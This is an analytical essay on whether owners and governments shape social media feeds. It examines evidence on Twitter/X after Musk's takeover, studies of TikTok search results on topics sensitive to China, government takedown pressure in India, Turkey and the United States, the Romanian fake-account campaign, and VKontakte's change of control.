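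Only the company could study the change much better. Twitter left 1 per cent of users without ranking, and they were the comparison group that a before-and-after study would need. If X kept the group after the sale, its engineers could repeat the 2020 calculation for any later month.

### What both feeds have in common

Because both feeds come from the same platform on the same day, these comparisons also miss any change that affects both, such as a change in moderation or membership.

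On a hypothetical platform, 600 liberal and 400 conservative users each post once a day, and the feed shows everyone a random selection. Conservative posts make up 40 per cent of it. If half of the liberals left, that share would rise to 57 per cent (400 of 700 posts) without any change to the ranking code. A chronological feed would change in much the same way, so a researcher comparing the two feeds would report no tilt.

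*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) found in survey data that Democrats used to be more likely than Republicans to use X and post on it, and that Republicans are now more likely to do both. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform*, Democrats once outnumbered Republicans on the platform by about 20 percentage points, but the two are now nearly level, and conservatives post slightly more.

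Ranking posts by engagement would add to the effect of users leaving, because the likes of those who remain determine what spreads. The owner influences this only indirectly, by making the platform more or less welcoming.

The decline in the quality of shared news shows how hard it is to separate the causes. In *Declining information quality under new platform governance*, Özturan, Quintana-Mathé and colleagues (2025) collected links to news sites from January 2022 to April 2023, using a 10 per cent sample of all tweets and a fixed panel of 1.6 million US users matched to voter records. They scored each site with ratings from the company NewsGuard, which run from 0 to 100 (the *Wall Street Journal* gets 100 and the conspiracy site Infowars 7.5), and tracked the monthly average.

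In the voter panel, the average NewsGuard score had been rising by 0.34 points a month before the sale. It dropped by 1.45 points at the sale and then fell by 0.37 points a month. In the worldwide sample, the average dropped by 1.39 points and then fell by 0.27 points a month. These changes are small, and the average stayed in NewsGuard's top band. The timing fits the sale, because the drop was significant only when the researchers placed the break in October 2022 or later.

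After Musk bought Twitter, the number of links to high-quality sites fell by 17 per cent in the worldwide sample, while the number to low-quality sites hardly changed (−0.3 per cent). This may be because news organisations and their readers went elsewhere, because the platform made links less visible and people stopped bothering to post them, or because reinstated accounts changed the mix of links.

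Özturan and colleagues list explanations of these kinds and say that their data cannot distinguish between them. The study measured what people shared, not what the feed showed. X's new data access rules ended the collection in May 2023, so the study does not show whether the decline continued.

Columbia Business School's *Elon Musk and Twitter* reports that average daily engagement with fact-checkers' accounts fell from 76.9 to 36.9 between early 2022 and early 2023. The drop could reflect lower ranking in the feed, fewer interested users, or both.

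Barrie (2023), in *Did the Musk takeover boost contentious actors on Twitter?*, looked at accounts that had bought verification. Engagement rose for users in general after the takeover, but it rose more for accounts active in far-right networks. Without the comparison to other users, all of the far-right accounts' gain could be mistaken for the effect of a change in their favour.

### Users' opinions before and after the sale

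Serlin and Yorgason measured the combined effect of the changes. They used the American Trends Panel, in which the Pew Research Center questions the same people repeatedly, and chose 145 questions on social and policy issues that Pew had asked both before and after the sale. The answers came from 8,362 people between January 2020 and September 2024. The researchers compared people who had used Twitter daily in May 2021, long before Musk's offer, with everyone else. They calculated how much each group's answers changed after October 2022 and attributed the difference between the groups to what had happened at Twitter.

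Daily users moved right by 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations relative to the others. The lowest estimate is about a third of the gap between men and women on the same questions before the sale. Serlin and Yorgason compare the shift to the results of an experiment that paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead, which moved them left by 0.07 standard deviations on issues that Fox covered heavily and by 0.035 on other issues.

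The method assumes that, without the sale, the politics of daily Twitter users would have changed in the same way as everyone else's. Serlin and Yorgason tested this assumption. Daily users had not been drifting right before the sale. People who used other social networks but were not daily Twitter users showed little or no shift, and neither did people who resembled Twitter users in age, education and other traits. A separate survey, the American National Election Studies panel, gave somewhat larger effects. These are good checks, and an unrelated cause would have to be oddly specific to Twitter to produce all of these results.

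The issues on which people moved hint at the owner's influence. Daily users shifted on race, on whether the economy is fair, and on the war in Ukraine, where Musk had called early for peace on terms favourable to Russia. They did not shift on climate change, where he is less conservative, or on immigration and abortion, where Serlin and Yorgason argue that he also departs from the Republican line. But with one owner and about a dozen topics, some match between his views and the results would not be hard to find. The finding on Ukraine is the most persuasive, because Gauthier and colleagues found a shift on the same subject with a completely different method.

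King's College London's *Study examines impact of billionaire's social media acquisition on political views* (2026) attributes the shift to changes "including altered algorithms and greater prominence for paid accounts". The study cannot support an explanation that specific. It shows that something about Twitter after October 2022 changed its regular users' views, but the cause could have been the ranking, the returning accounts, the departures or Musk's own posts. Its result also includes the effects of changes that another owner might have made, such as showing more posts from strangers.

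As in the *Nature* experiment, party support did not change on average. Republicans who had used Twitter daily became warmer towards their party, while strong Democrats moved the other way, and the two shifts roughly cancelled out.

Liberals were much more likely than others to stop using the platform. The rightward shift on issues came from people who still used it daily in March 2024, while those who had stopped using it daily showed no change relative to non-users. Serlin and Yorgason do not claim that quitting protected anyone, since the people who quit may already have been the hardest to persuade. They conclude that departures limit an owner's power over users. The limit applies only to the people who leave, because those who stay get a feed with fewer liberals posting in it.

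## Did TikTok's feed favour the Chinese government under ByteDance?

Researchers could compare Twitter's feed before and after its sale. TikTok's American service had one owner until January 2026, so anyone who suspected a tilt towards Beijing had to compare it with other companies' platforms. Most of the researchers who did so counted hashtags or sorted the videos returned by searches for words such as "Tibet", rather than studying the main feed. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told Congress in March 2023 that the company did not suppress posts about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 or about the Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people whom China has detained in large numbers in its Xinjiang region.

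### Counting hashtags

In November 2023 TikTok answered accusations of bias against Israel by comparing the number of posts under various hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. The Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI) applied the same method to subjects that matter to Beijing in *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023). NCRI is an American group that studies online influence campaigns and works with Rutgers University. Its analysts counted posts under 60 hashtags in December 2023. Instagram had more users, so they expected 1.5 to 2 Instagram posts for every TikTok post.

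| Hashtags about | Instagram posts for each TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Pop culture | 2.2 |
| US politics | 2.6 |
| Support for Israel | 6.2 |
| Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |
| Support for Kashmir | 0.002 (TikTok had over 600 times as many) |

NCRI reported "a strong possibility" that TikTok was promoting or demoting content according to the Chinese government's interests. Critics soon gave other explanations for the gaps.

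Paul Matzko, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that NCRI had counted every post since each platform began. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017. When American interest in Tibet jumped in December 2016, Instagram already had hundreds of millions of users. Matzko also cites a jump in 2008, but Instagram did not exist then. He added that TikTok's users are younger, and that people who were students during the Tibetan protests of 2008 are more likely to post about Tibet now than people who were toddlers.

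The control group was weak too. Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* found 19.4 Instagram posts for every TikTok post under #Potus, a wider gap than Taiwan's, but only 0.6 under #Trump2024. The magazine also pointed out that post counts don't measure views. TikTok had said that #standwithIsrael had 68 per cent more views per video in the United States than #freePalestine, although it may have had fewer videos.

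J. Nathan Matias, who studies platform algorithms, made the most basic objection in a comment on Schneier (2024), *TikTok Editorial Analysis*, a blog post whose author had at first thought the method sound. Different people use the two platforms and post about different things. A hashtag count mostly measures what users post, so nobody can infer from it what the algorithm does.

Kashmir is the clearest case of a government changing the supply of posts. India banned TikTok in June 2020, when the app had around 200 million users there, according to ISAS's *India's Tryst with TikTok*. Instagram remained available, so Indians who might have argued against Kashmiri independence could still do so there but not on TikTok. The ban can't be the full explanation, because removing users doesn't account for the 229 million posts TikTok had under three pro-Kashmir hashtags. *Reason* suggested that someone,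 Chinese or not, might have run a network of bots. It also found 8.8 million Instagram posts under plain #Kashmir, some of which may have made the same case.

Matzko and Reason thought these flaws meant the count could not settle the question either way. Matzko asked for a study of both platforms over the same period.

### What the search box returned

NCRI researchers and Rutgers psychologists ran a better test, reported in *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025). The first of the paper's three studies examined search results. In July 2024 the team opened 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, all posing as 16-year-olds in the United States. Each account searched for one of four words: "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" or "Tiananmen". The team aimed to collect the first 300 results for each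 word on each platform and got 3,435 in total. Two analysts sorted the results independently, and a third settled disagreements.

Adding the four searches together gives these shares:

| Results that were | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical of China's government | 8% | 47% | 29% |
| Favourable to it | 24% | 24% | 31% |
| Neutral | 15% | 24% | 29% |
| Irrelevant to the search | 53% | 5% | 10% |

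TikTok returned a smaller share of critical videos than either rival for all four search terms. It did not return a larger share of favourable videos overall, and for "Xinjiang" its share was much smaller (24 per cent, against 49 on Instagram and 53 on YouTube). More than half of TikTok's results were unrelated to the search. Among the rest, about half favoured Beijing, compared with a quarter on Instagram and a third on YouTube. A user who ignored the unrelated videos would therefore have seen a more favourable picture of China on TikTok, mainly because it showed so little criticism.

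The analysts used the label "favourable" broadly. They applied it to denials of the Tiananmen massacre, but also to official travel promotions and idyllic scenes of village life. They counted factual news reports about the massacre as neutral. These choices are defensible, since Beijing does promote its border regions through travel videos, but they mean that a video of a mountain lake can count as favourable to the government.

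The design addresses several of the objections to the hashtag count. It records what a user would see, and taking the first 300 results gives an older platform much less of an advantage than counting every post, though old videos could still appear. It also compares TikTok with YouTube as well as Instagram. Critical videos made up 84 per cent of Instagram's results for "Uyghur", 19 per cent of YouTube's and 11 per cent of TikTok's. TikTok's share looks extraordinarily low next to Instagram's but only modestly lower than YouTube's, so Instagram looks like the outlier. For "Tiananmen", the two American platforms were close, at 57 and 65 per cent, and TikTok was much lower, at 20 per cent.

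Matias's point about supply still applies, because nobody knows how many critical videos TikTok held to begin with. The search for "Tiananmen" ran out after 158 results, which might be because TikTok had removed or hidden videos, or because its users had posted few.

The bigger limitation is that Finkelstein and colleagues tested search, whereas most people on TikTok watch what the "For You" feed shows them and never search for "Xinjiang". A company could manipulate its search results without manipulating the feed, or the reverse. The accounts also had no history, so they are weak evidence of what a long-time user's personalised results would be.

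### Likes against results

TikTok's users may have preferred the favourable videos, and the system may have given them what they liked. Finkelstein and colleagues' second study addressed this by comparing the number of favourable and critical results with the likes and comments each kind had received.

| | Favourable results for each critical one | Average likes on a favourable video, relative to a critical one |
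|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2.98 | 0.25 |
| Instagram | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| YouTube | 1.05 | 0.42 |

On TikTok, critical videos averaged about 114,000 likes and favourable ones about 28,000, yet the search returned three times as many favourable ones. Critical videos also averaged more comments. All three platforms returned more favourable videos than likes alone would predict, by a factor of 12 on TikTok, roughly 4 on Instagram and roughly 2.5 on YouTube. The researchers concluded that engagement could not explain TikTok's results and that propaganda probably played some part in them.

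The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it sets a number of videos against an average number of likes per video. Suppose an app held only 40 videos about a city: 30 tourist clips with 25,000 likes each and 10 protest videos with 100,000 each. An unranked search that returned all 40 would produce three favourable results for every critical one and a likes ratio of 0.25, almost exactly TikTok's figures. To show suppression, the researchers would have to know what the search left out.

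The likes are also some evidence that TikTok did not suppress the whole subject. A video gets 114,000 likes only if a great many people see it, so TikTok must have distributed at least some critical videos very widely. It may still have let a few hits through and held back the rest, which would raise the average.

### Six accounts in Poland

Researchers at NASK, a Polish state research institute, adapted the method for Europe. For *Algorithm Manipulation* (Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek, 2026), they created six new accounts posing as Polish users aged up to 25. Twice a week from mid-July to mid-October 2025, three accounts searched for each of six Polish terms and recorded the first 20 results, for a total of 9,593.

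| Search term (in Polish) | Pro-China | Critical | Neutral | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 59% | 1% | 37% | 3% |
| Tibet | 45% | 1% | 40% | 14% |
| Human rights in China | 35% | 34% | 1% | 30% |
| Tiananmen Square massacre | 6% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Taiwan | 0% | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Re-education camps in China | 1% | 10% | 0% | 89% |

Krzyśpiak and colleagues conclude that a Pole searching for sensitive subjects, including human rights and re-education camps, would get "overwhelmingly pro-Chinese" content. Their figures support this for Xinjiang and, less strongly, for Tibet. For human rights, pro-China and critical results were equally common. The search for re-education camps returned mostly irrelevant results, such as weight-loss videos, and nearly all the results about the camps were critical. Across all six search terms, about 24 per cent of results were pro-China and 21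 per cent critical.

The wording of the searches probably explains some of the variation. "Xinjiang" and "Taiwan" are places, and travel videos dominated the results for both. Beijing's supporters are unlikely to put the phrase "Tiananmen Square massacre" on their own videos. The American team had searched for only "Tiananmen" a year earlier and found far less criticism, but the wording, country and year all differed, so the two results don't conflict.

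Six accounts are enough to describe what a new user in Poland would have seen on TikTok's website for these six search terms, and repeating the searches for three months reduces the risk that one unusual day skewed the results. But the 9,593 results are not 9,593 independent observations, because they came from the same few accounts making the same searches. The top 20 on a Thursday probably contained many of the videos from the Monday before. Adding more accounts of the same kind would not have helped much, because the accounts differed so little from one another. The study did not cover older users, accounts with a viewing history, phones or, most importantly, the feed itself. By comparison, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), an audit of how the feed treated American parties, ran 323 experiments covering about 394,000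 videos.

NASK's researchers also dropped the comparison with other platforms and did not record likes or views. Without figures for Instagram or YouTube, TikTok's 59 per cent for Xinjiang is hard to interpret. The American study had found 53 per cent for the same region on YouTube, which Google owns.

Another problem is how Krzyśpiak and colleagues interpret their results. They treat pro-China videos as propaganda and unrelated videos as a tactic to distract the user. They suggest that the mostly critical results for Tiananmen might be a deliberate "sacrifice" to make the platform look impartial, and that the neutral results for Taiwan might be a way of controlling discussion. Any of these interpretations might be true, but the results cannot test for manipulation if every possible result counts as evidence of it. Their summary is more careful, and says they cannot tell whether the algorithm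 or the number of propaganda channels on TikTok was responsible.

### TikTok use and opinions of China

In their third study, Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed 1,214 American adults. They asked respondents how long they spent on six platforms each day, how they rated the human rights records of ten countries on a scale from 1 to 10, and whether they thought China was one of the world's most desirable travel destinations.

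People who spent more time on TikTok tended to rate China's human rights record higher (a correlation of 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlations for the other platforms ranged from 0.19 for Facebook to 0.28 for Instagram, and the difference between TikTok and Instagram was not statistically significant. After the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, party and use of the other platforms, each step up in TikTok time was associated with a rating 0.18 points higher on the ten-point scale, so five steps would add less than one point. Each step was also associated with 16 per cent higher odds of calling China a top travel destination.

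NCRI's report of August 2024, a preliminary version with partly overlapping data, called the survey result a sign of "successful indoctrination". According to Unsafe Science's *My Finest Hour*, people who used TikTok for more than three hours a day were about 50 per cent more pro-China than people who never used it. KQED's *TikTok Stacking Algorithms in Chinese Government's Favor, Study Claims* reported that TikTok forcefully denied the report's claims. The journal version no longer uses the phrase "successful indoctrination" and states that the survey cannot show cause.

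The survey cannot show whether using TikTok makes people view China more favourably, because the researchers only observed who used the app and did not assign people to use it. People who already like China may enjoy an app where they see more of it, or something else might lead people both to use TikTok and to like China. Statistical controls help only with factors the survey measured. Age was one of them, and it matters a great deal because younger people use TikTok more and rate China higher. The survey did not measure distrust of the American government or interest in foreign cultures, either of which could make someone open to a Chinese app and to China.

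Time on Facebook, which no Chinese company owns, also predicted a better opinion of China's human rights record after all the controls, with a coefficient of 0.146 compared with 0.182 for TikTok. This is a reason for caution about the TikTok result, because some heavy users of social media may just give generous ratings. The published analysis covers only the ratings for China, so it does not rule this out. Comparing each person's rating for China with their ratings for Iran or Sudan would be a simple check.

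An experiment avoids these problems by assigning people at random. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some saw real TikTok videos by influencers who present China favourably, some saw videos from Chinese state media, and some saw only unrelated entertainment. The influencers' videos improved people's opinion of China, including its economy and political system, while the state media videos worsened it.

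So videos of this kind can change opinions, at least immediately afterwards and among people who had been told they might see Chinese government content. The experiment does not show whether TikTok's algorithm promotes such videos, and Incerti and colleagues found that they appear relatively rarely in users' feeds. The experiment also tested the effect of adding favourable videos, whereas TikTok's search results stood out for their shortage of critical ones. The effect of that shortage on viewers remains untested.

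### Why were critical videos scarce?

The 2024 search results could be explained by an order from Beijing, or by TikTok hiding videos awkward for Beijing without an order, to protect ByteDance's business in China. The two look identical from outside. The difference may not matter much to a user, and in both cases the cause would be ByteDance's home state, as the ownership view predicts.

ByteDance's past makes self-censorship believable. NCRI lists several incidents, including a 2019 *Guardian* report that TikTok had told its moderators to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square. That year TikTok also blocked an American teenager who had posted about the Uyghurs, and later restored her account. Former employees of TopBuzz, a ByteDance news app, said in 2022 that the company had promoted soft pro-China stories there and suppressed criticism. But these reports are about earlier years or,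 in the TopBuzz case, another product, so they don't establish what TikTok was doing in July 2024.

A company might also avoid all political content because it upsets advertisers. That rule would look pro-Beijing even if nobody had China in mind. If half of a hundred videos about Xinjiang were about detention camps and half about food and scenery, removing everything political would leave only the food and scenery, which is more or less how the Chinese government would like the region to appear. The obvious test is to search for subjects that embarrass other governments and see whether TikTok suppresses those too. Finkelstein and colleagues did not run this test. Krzyśpiak and colleagues recommend a similar one for future work, with anti-American and anti-Japanese content as the comparison.

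What users choose to post is a stronger explanation than a dislike of criticism of China among TikTok's audience, because the critical videos got four times as many likes. A platform full of teenagers may have few videos about Tibet, and a search engine that runs short of relevant videos will fill the page with irrelevant ones.

State-linked accounts certainly post pro-China videos. In September 2025, NASK's team saw such videos about Xinjiang increase around the 70th anniversary of the region's founding as an autonomous region, while Chinese state media ran a campaign on the same theme. A Polish-language channel run by an employee of China Media Group, the state broadcaster, ranked high in the results. Other accounts may post these videos for money, without instruction. Incerti and colleagues identified 204 pro-China influencers and 24 state media accounts on TikTok, and estimated that a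 typical influencer earned $400 to $800 a month from the videos. But accounts like these can post on any platform, and they may well be why YouTube returned so many favourable videos about Xinjiang. They would explain why TikTok had so few critical videos only if they posted enough to crowd those videos out. In that case, TikTok's share of favourable results should have been higher than its rivals', and it was not.

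The 2024 results look more like avoidance than promotion. TikTok returned fewer videos of every relevant kind on Xinjiang than its rivals did, including videos favourable to Beijing. The company may have been avoiding the subject, out of fear of Beijing or a general dislike of politics, or it may have had few videos about it. If TikTok had been promoting China's message, its results would probably have included more favourable videos. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that Beijing may itself prefer people not to think about Xinjiang at all, but they came up with this idea after seeing the data and call it speculative.

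### What the US government told the court

Intelligence agencies might have evidence that outside researchers lack, and the US government had every reason to present its best evidence when TikTok challenged the divestiture law in a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. But according to a passage of the court's opinion quoted by Reason, the government admitted that it "lacks specific intelligence" showing that China had coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States, in the past or at the time. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, took this to mean that the concern was still conjectural.

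The government made a stronger claim about other countries, saying that the company had complied with Chinese demands rather than merely that it could. It said that ByteDance and TikTok's global business had acted "in response to PRC demands to censor content outside of China". The statement gives no country, date or subject, so readers cannot tell whether it refers to one deleted video or a standing policy, and nobody outside the government can check it.

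In the case of the United States, the government only predicted that ByteDance would try to comply if China asked. Besides Chinese law, it cited a Communist Party committee inside the company. In 2022 the company's chief editor led the committee, which had at least 138 members in the Beijing office, including some senior managers. The government also argued that TikTok's US operations relied heavily on ByteDance. TikTok's own witnesses had supported that argument by describing the American app as an integrated part of the global platform. The judges gave the government's assessment great weight, as courts usually do on national security, and found the evidence persuasive.

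The government's admission that it lacks intelligence showing manipulation is weaker evidence against manipulation if it is hard to detect. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, had told Congress that it "would be difficult to detect", and he was probably right, given how little the search studies could establish. But the same difficulty would make a false accusation hard to disprove, and it is no reason to think that manipulation took place.

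The US government's lawyers also named Taiwan as a possible future flashpoint. Krzyśpiak and colleagues found no video pressing Beijing's claim to the island among their 1,616 results for "Taiwan". That is fairly good evidence about one country during an ordinary summer and autumn, but the US government feared what TikTok might show during a war.

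## Can a government influence a feed that it does not own?

The US case against TikTok rested mainly on what Chinese law let Beijing demand of ByteDance, rather than on any shares Beijing held. Other governments have influenced foreign platforms they did not own. A government can order a platform to remove posts, threaten its local staff or its access to the country, or pressure its executives in private. It can also run accounts that exploit the ranking from outside.

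### Removal orders in India

Indian law protects a platform from liability for what its users post. Under section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, a platform loses that protection if it fails to remove unlawful content, as Digital Policy Alert's *Karnataka High Court dismissed X Corp’s writ petition* explains. Officials send notices about such content through an online portal called Sahyog. Section 69A of the act also lets the government block content, but only after following a set procedure.

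X went to court after the Ministry of Railways ordered it to take down posts about a stampede at New Delhi Railway Station, according to Newslaundry's *HC dismisses X plea challenging govt portal over takedown orders* (2025). The company argued that the government's takedown portal let officials avoid the safeguards in section 69A. The Karnataka High Court dismissed the case on 24 September 2025. The judge also held that foreign corporations, including X, cannot invoke the constitutional right to free speech, according to Supreme Today's *Karnataka High Court Rejects X Corp’s Challenge to Government Takedown Portal*.

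X appealed and disputed the judge's finding that it intended to defy Indian law. According to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*, X told the court that it had received 29,118 government removal requests between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or about 147 a day. X had a reason to appear compliant, but the count is still good evidence that the orders work. It doesn't show how many requests were political, and some may have concerned fraud or impersonation. The appeal concerns whether the notices are lawful.

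### Turkey's threat to slow down Twitter

On 13 May 2023, the day before Turkey's presidential election, Twitter announced that it had restricted some content there. The blocked accounts included those of two government critics, according to the Georgetown Free Speech Project's *Twitter blocks content in Turkey prior to presidential election*. People in other countries could still see the material. When a columnist accused Musk of censoring the opposition, Musk replied that the alternative was to "have Twitter throttled in its entirety", according to JURIST's *Türkiye users' access to Twitter restricted ahead of presidential election* (2023).

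The threat was credible because Turkey had restricted Twitter three months earlier, after an earthquake. OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, found in *Turkey blocked Twitter following deadly earthquake* that the first step in connecting to Twitter had slowed from about 70 milliseconds to more than 3 seconds on at least four Turkish networks. Other networks blocked the site altogether. Turkey could also fine platforms that rejected its demands.

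Twitter confirmed in an announcement that it restricted the content. The evidence that Turkey threatened to throttle the service that week is Musk's statement, which is consistent with what had happened in February. None of this evidence shows that the restrictions affected the vote, and the dispute over them may have drawn extra attention to the blocked accounts.

Musk's views on free speech made little difference to how Twitter dealt with governments after he bought it, although he had promised to make it a "common digital town square". The Georgetown project cites an analysis by the news outlet Rest of World that found Twitter under Musk had fully complied with 83 per cent of removal requests from governments and courts.

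### The White House and Facebook

The best record of informal pressure comes from the United States, because a lawsuit gave the plaintiffs access to officials' emails. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials over the suppression of posts about COVID-19 and elections. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024).

In early 2021 White House staff began asking Facebook about posts that might discourage people from getting vaccinated. In March Andy Slavitt, an adviser on the pandemic, wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". In April Facebook told officials that a video by the broadcaster Tucker Carlson did not break its rules, and that it would demote the video instead of removing it. Rob Flaherty, the director of digital strategy, demanded to know why the video did not break the rules. He also asked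 "how much content is being demoted" and how quickly. That July the Surgeon General publicly urged platforms to redesign their recommendation algorithms, and President Biden said they were "killing people".

During those months, Facebook changed its ranking to apply "stronger demotions" to a wider range of content. In May it began to demote all posts from individuals who repeatedly shared material that fact-checkers had judged false, which is much like giving those people's posts a multiplier below 1.

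The court ruled by six votes to three that none of the plaintiffs had standing, because none had shown a substantial risk that the officials would soon cause a platform to restrict them. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. The majority accepted that officials had "played a role" in some decisions, but noted that Facebook had expanded its rules on COVID-19 misinformation before the White House began writing to it.

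Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, saw coercion in the same emails. He wrote that Facebook relies on a US law that protects it from liability for users' posts, and on American diplomats to defend its interests abroad. It also fears an antitrust suit, which Zuckerberg had called an "existential" threat. The government has most of this leverage because Facebook is based in the United States.

Facebook behaved much as a company would if it already disliked vaccine misinformation and was also afraid of the White House. The best evidence of coercion would be a rule that Facebook adopted against its own judgement. Alito's strongest example is Facebook's promise to remove groups and accounts that pushed "sensationalized" claims about vaccine risks, even though the company conceded that users' stories about their own experiences were often true.

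The plaintiffs settled with the government in March 2026. The decree limits officials' ability to threaten platforms into suppressing protected speech, "including through altering their algorithms", according to the Missouri Attorney General's Office. It binds three agencies for ten years but covers only the plaintiffs' accounts, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. The settlement is weak evidence about what happened in 2021, because the Trump administration was settling a complaint about its predecessor.

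### The apps and groups that tracked immigration agents

When the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) announced that settlement, it condemned "unlawful government coercion of social media companies". The department was then defending itself against much the same accusation over ICEBlock, an app on which people reported sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi had said that her office "reached out to Apple today demanding" that it remove the app. Apple removed it that day. According to Fortune (2025), Apple told the developer, Joshua Aaron, that information from law enforcement showed the app broke its rules. Aaron says in his lawsuit that Apple's lawyers had spent five weeks vetting the app before approving it.

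Facebook, which runs a feed rather than an app store, also disabled a group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland". The group's creator, Kassandra Rosado, and the maker of Eyes Up, a video app that Apple had removed, sued government officials. On 17 April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso found that they would probably succeed in showing that officials had violated the First Amendment. According to the Miami Herald, he wrote that the officials' statements might not be direct threats of prosecution but were "intimations of a threat". The U.S. District Court's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* forbids officials to take any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook into suppressing the group.

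This finding is preliminary, and the case was continuing in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. Aaron's separate case had produced no ruling by mid-November. In that case, the government argues that Apple had its own reasons for removing ICEBlock, much as the majority in *Murthy* reasoned about the platforms. The ICEBlock case differs because Bondi publicly took credit for the removal.

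### Fake accounts in Romania

A government can manipulate a feed's ranking without the company's cooperation. For example, fake likes can raise a video's ranking score as real ones do, unless the company detects them.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The outgoing president then declassified intelligence files on Georgescu's campaign. The files describe 797 old TikTok accounts that became active again to support him, and another 25,000 that became active two weeks before the vote, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*. The Record reported that, according to the files, someone spent $381,000 promoting him on TikTok without the labels that election law required. The constitutional court annulled the election before the second round.

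The evidence of fake activity is the strongest part of the case, because some of it comes from TikTok. The company said it had removed 78 accounts, run from inside Romania, that were promoting Georgescu. It had also removed nearly 45 million fake likes in the country since September, according to *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next*. That total covers all of Romania, so it is unclear how many of the likes were for him. The 78 accounts are also far fewer than 25,000, although TikTok may have counted only accounts it could tie to one operation.

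Russia's involvement is alleged. The files attribute the coordination to a "state actor", according to Radio Moldova, and RFE/RL reported that Romania's intelligence service believed Russia had backed the campaign. The campaign's effect on the vote is even less certain. Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024), in *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania’s Far-Right Candidate*, credit other platforms and paid advertisements as well as TikTok. Elena Lasconi, who was due to face Georgescu in the second round, condemned the annulment because nine million Romanians had expressed a preference.

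If the intelligence service is right, Russia manipulated a Chinese-owned feed and its owner failed to prevent it. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over that possible failure. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reported that the inquiry was still open more than a year later.

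### What changed at VKontakte

VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, had 88 million users in the country in 2014. According to The Moscow Times (2014), its founder, Pavel Durov, had been refusing requests from Russia's security service, the FSB, since 2011, including requests to block pages.

Durov said that in December 2013 the FSB demanded the personal details of people in a group that supported the Euromaidan protests in Ukraine. He said he refused, and that the conflict led him to sell his 12 per cent stake in VKontakte, according to The Moscow Times' *Vkontakte Founder Says Sold Shares Due to FSB Pressure* (2014). The buyer ran a phone company owned by the billionaire Alisher Usmanov. The sale gave Usmanov and his allies about 52 per cent of VKontakte, according to The Moscow Times' *Durov Sells Vkontakte Stake to Usmanov Ally* (2014).

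Durov remained chief executive for a few more months. In March 2014 Moscow prosecutors ordered him to close a group run by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the Kremlin just 'unfriend' the founder of Russia's Facebook?* reported that he refused, writing that he and his team would not "engage in political censorship". In April the board removed him on the grounds that he had submitted a resignation and his withdrawal of it was invalid, according to The Moscow Times' *Vkontakte Founder Learns He's Been Fired Through Media* (2014). He left Russia that month.

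The new owners gained the power to choose who answered the FSB. Over the previous three years, VKontakte had refused demands under pressure, and Durov had published some of the refusals on his own page. Managers appointed by Usmanov's side had less reason to refuse, and less reason to tell users about any demand they accepted. Global Voices' *Here's Why Mail.Ru's Complete Control Over VKontakte Is Bad News* (2014) treated Usmanov's record at the Kommersant publishing house, where a magazine's editor and the chief executive had lost their jobs, as a warning.

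Much of this story depends on the account of Durov, who posted what he said was a copy of the FSB's order. Usmanov's internet group, Mail.Ru, had also been trying to get control of VKontakte for years, and might have removed a rebellious founder without any help from the Kremlin. The reports from 2014 are evidence about who ran the company and could refuse the state, but they contain too little about how it then ranked posts to establish that the feed changed.

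### Who can refuse?

When a government pressures a company from outside, somebody at the company usually receives the demand and can refuse it, sue over it or publish it. Twitter announced the Turkish restrictions, and X took the Indian government to court. An owner who shares the government's aims removes that obstacle and can secretly promote or suppress material for years. The Indian government could order X to remove posts about a stampede, but that order could not make X promote favourable videos about the railways instead.

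A company's home government can have almost as much influence over it as an owner does. A foreign government can usually threaten only the company's business in one country, while the home government can reach its executives and all of its business. Durov could refuse the FSB as long as he kept his job at VKontakte. He then left Russia, but the company could not move out of Russian jurisdiction.

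Several of these cases fit the distinction badly, though. India's requests came from outside, but at 147 removals a day they were not piecemeal. The total is public only because X went to court, and a platform that complied quietly would not have revealed it. Neither China nor Russia owns Apple, yet it has routinely removed apps at their request, according to Axios' *ICEBlock creator sues Trump officials over Apple ban* (2025). The White House's contacts with Facebook continued until at least June 2022, mostly in private.

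The Romanian campaign was covert from the start, and nobody at TikTok had to agree to it. But it was fragile, because TikTok could delete the accounts once it found them.

Ownership does not guarantee secrecy either. Musk's thousandfold boost to his own tweets reached the press within days, because people inside Twitter talked.

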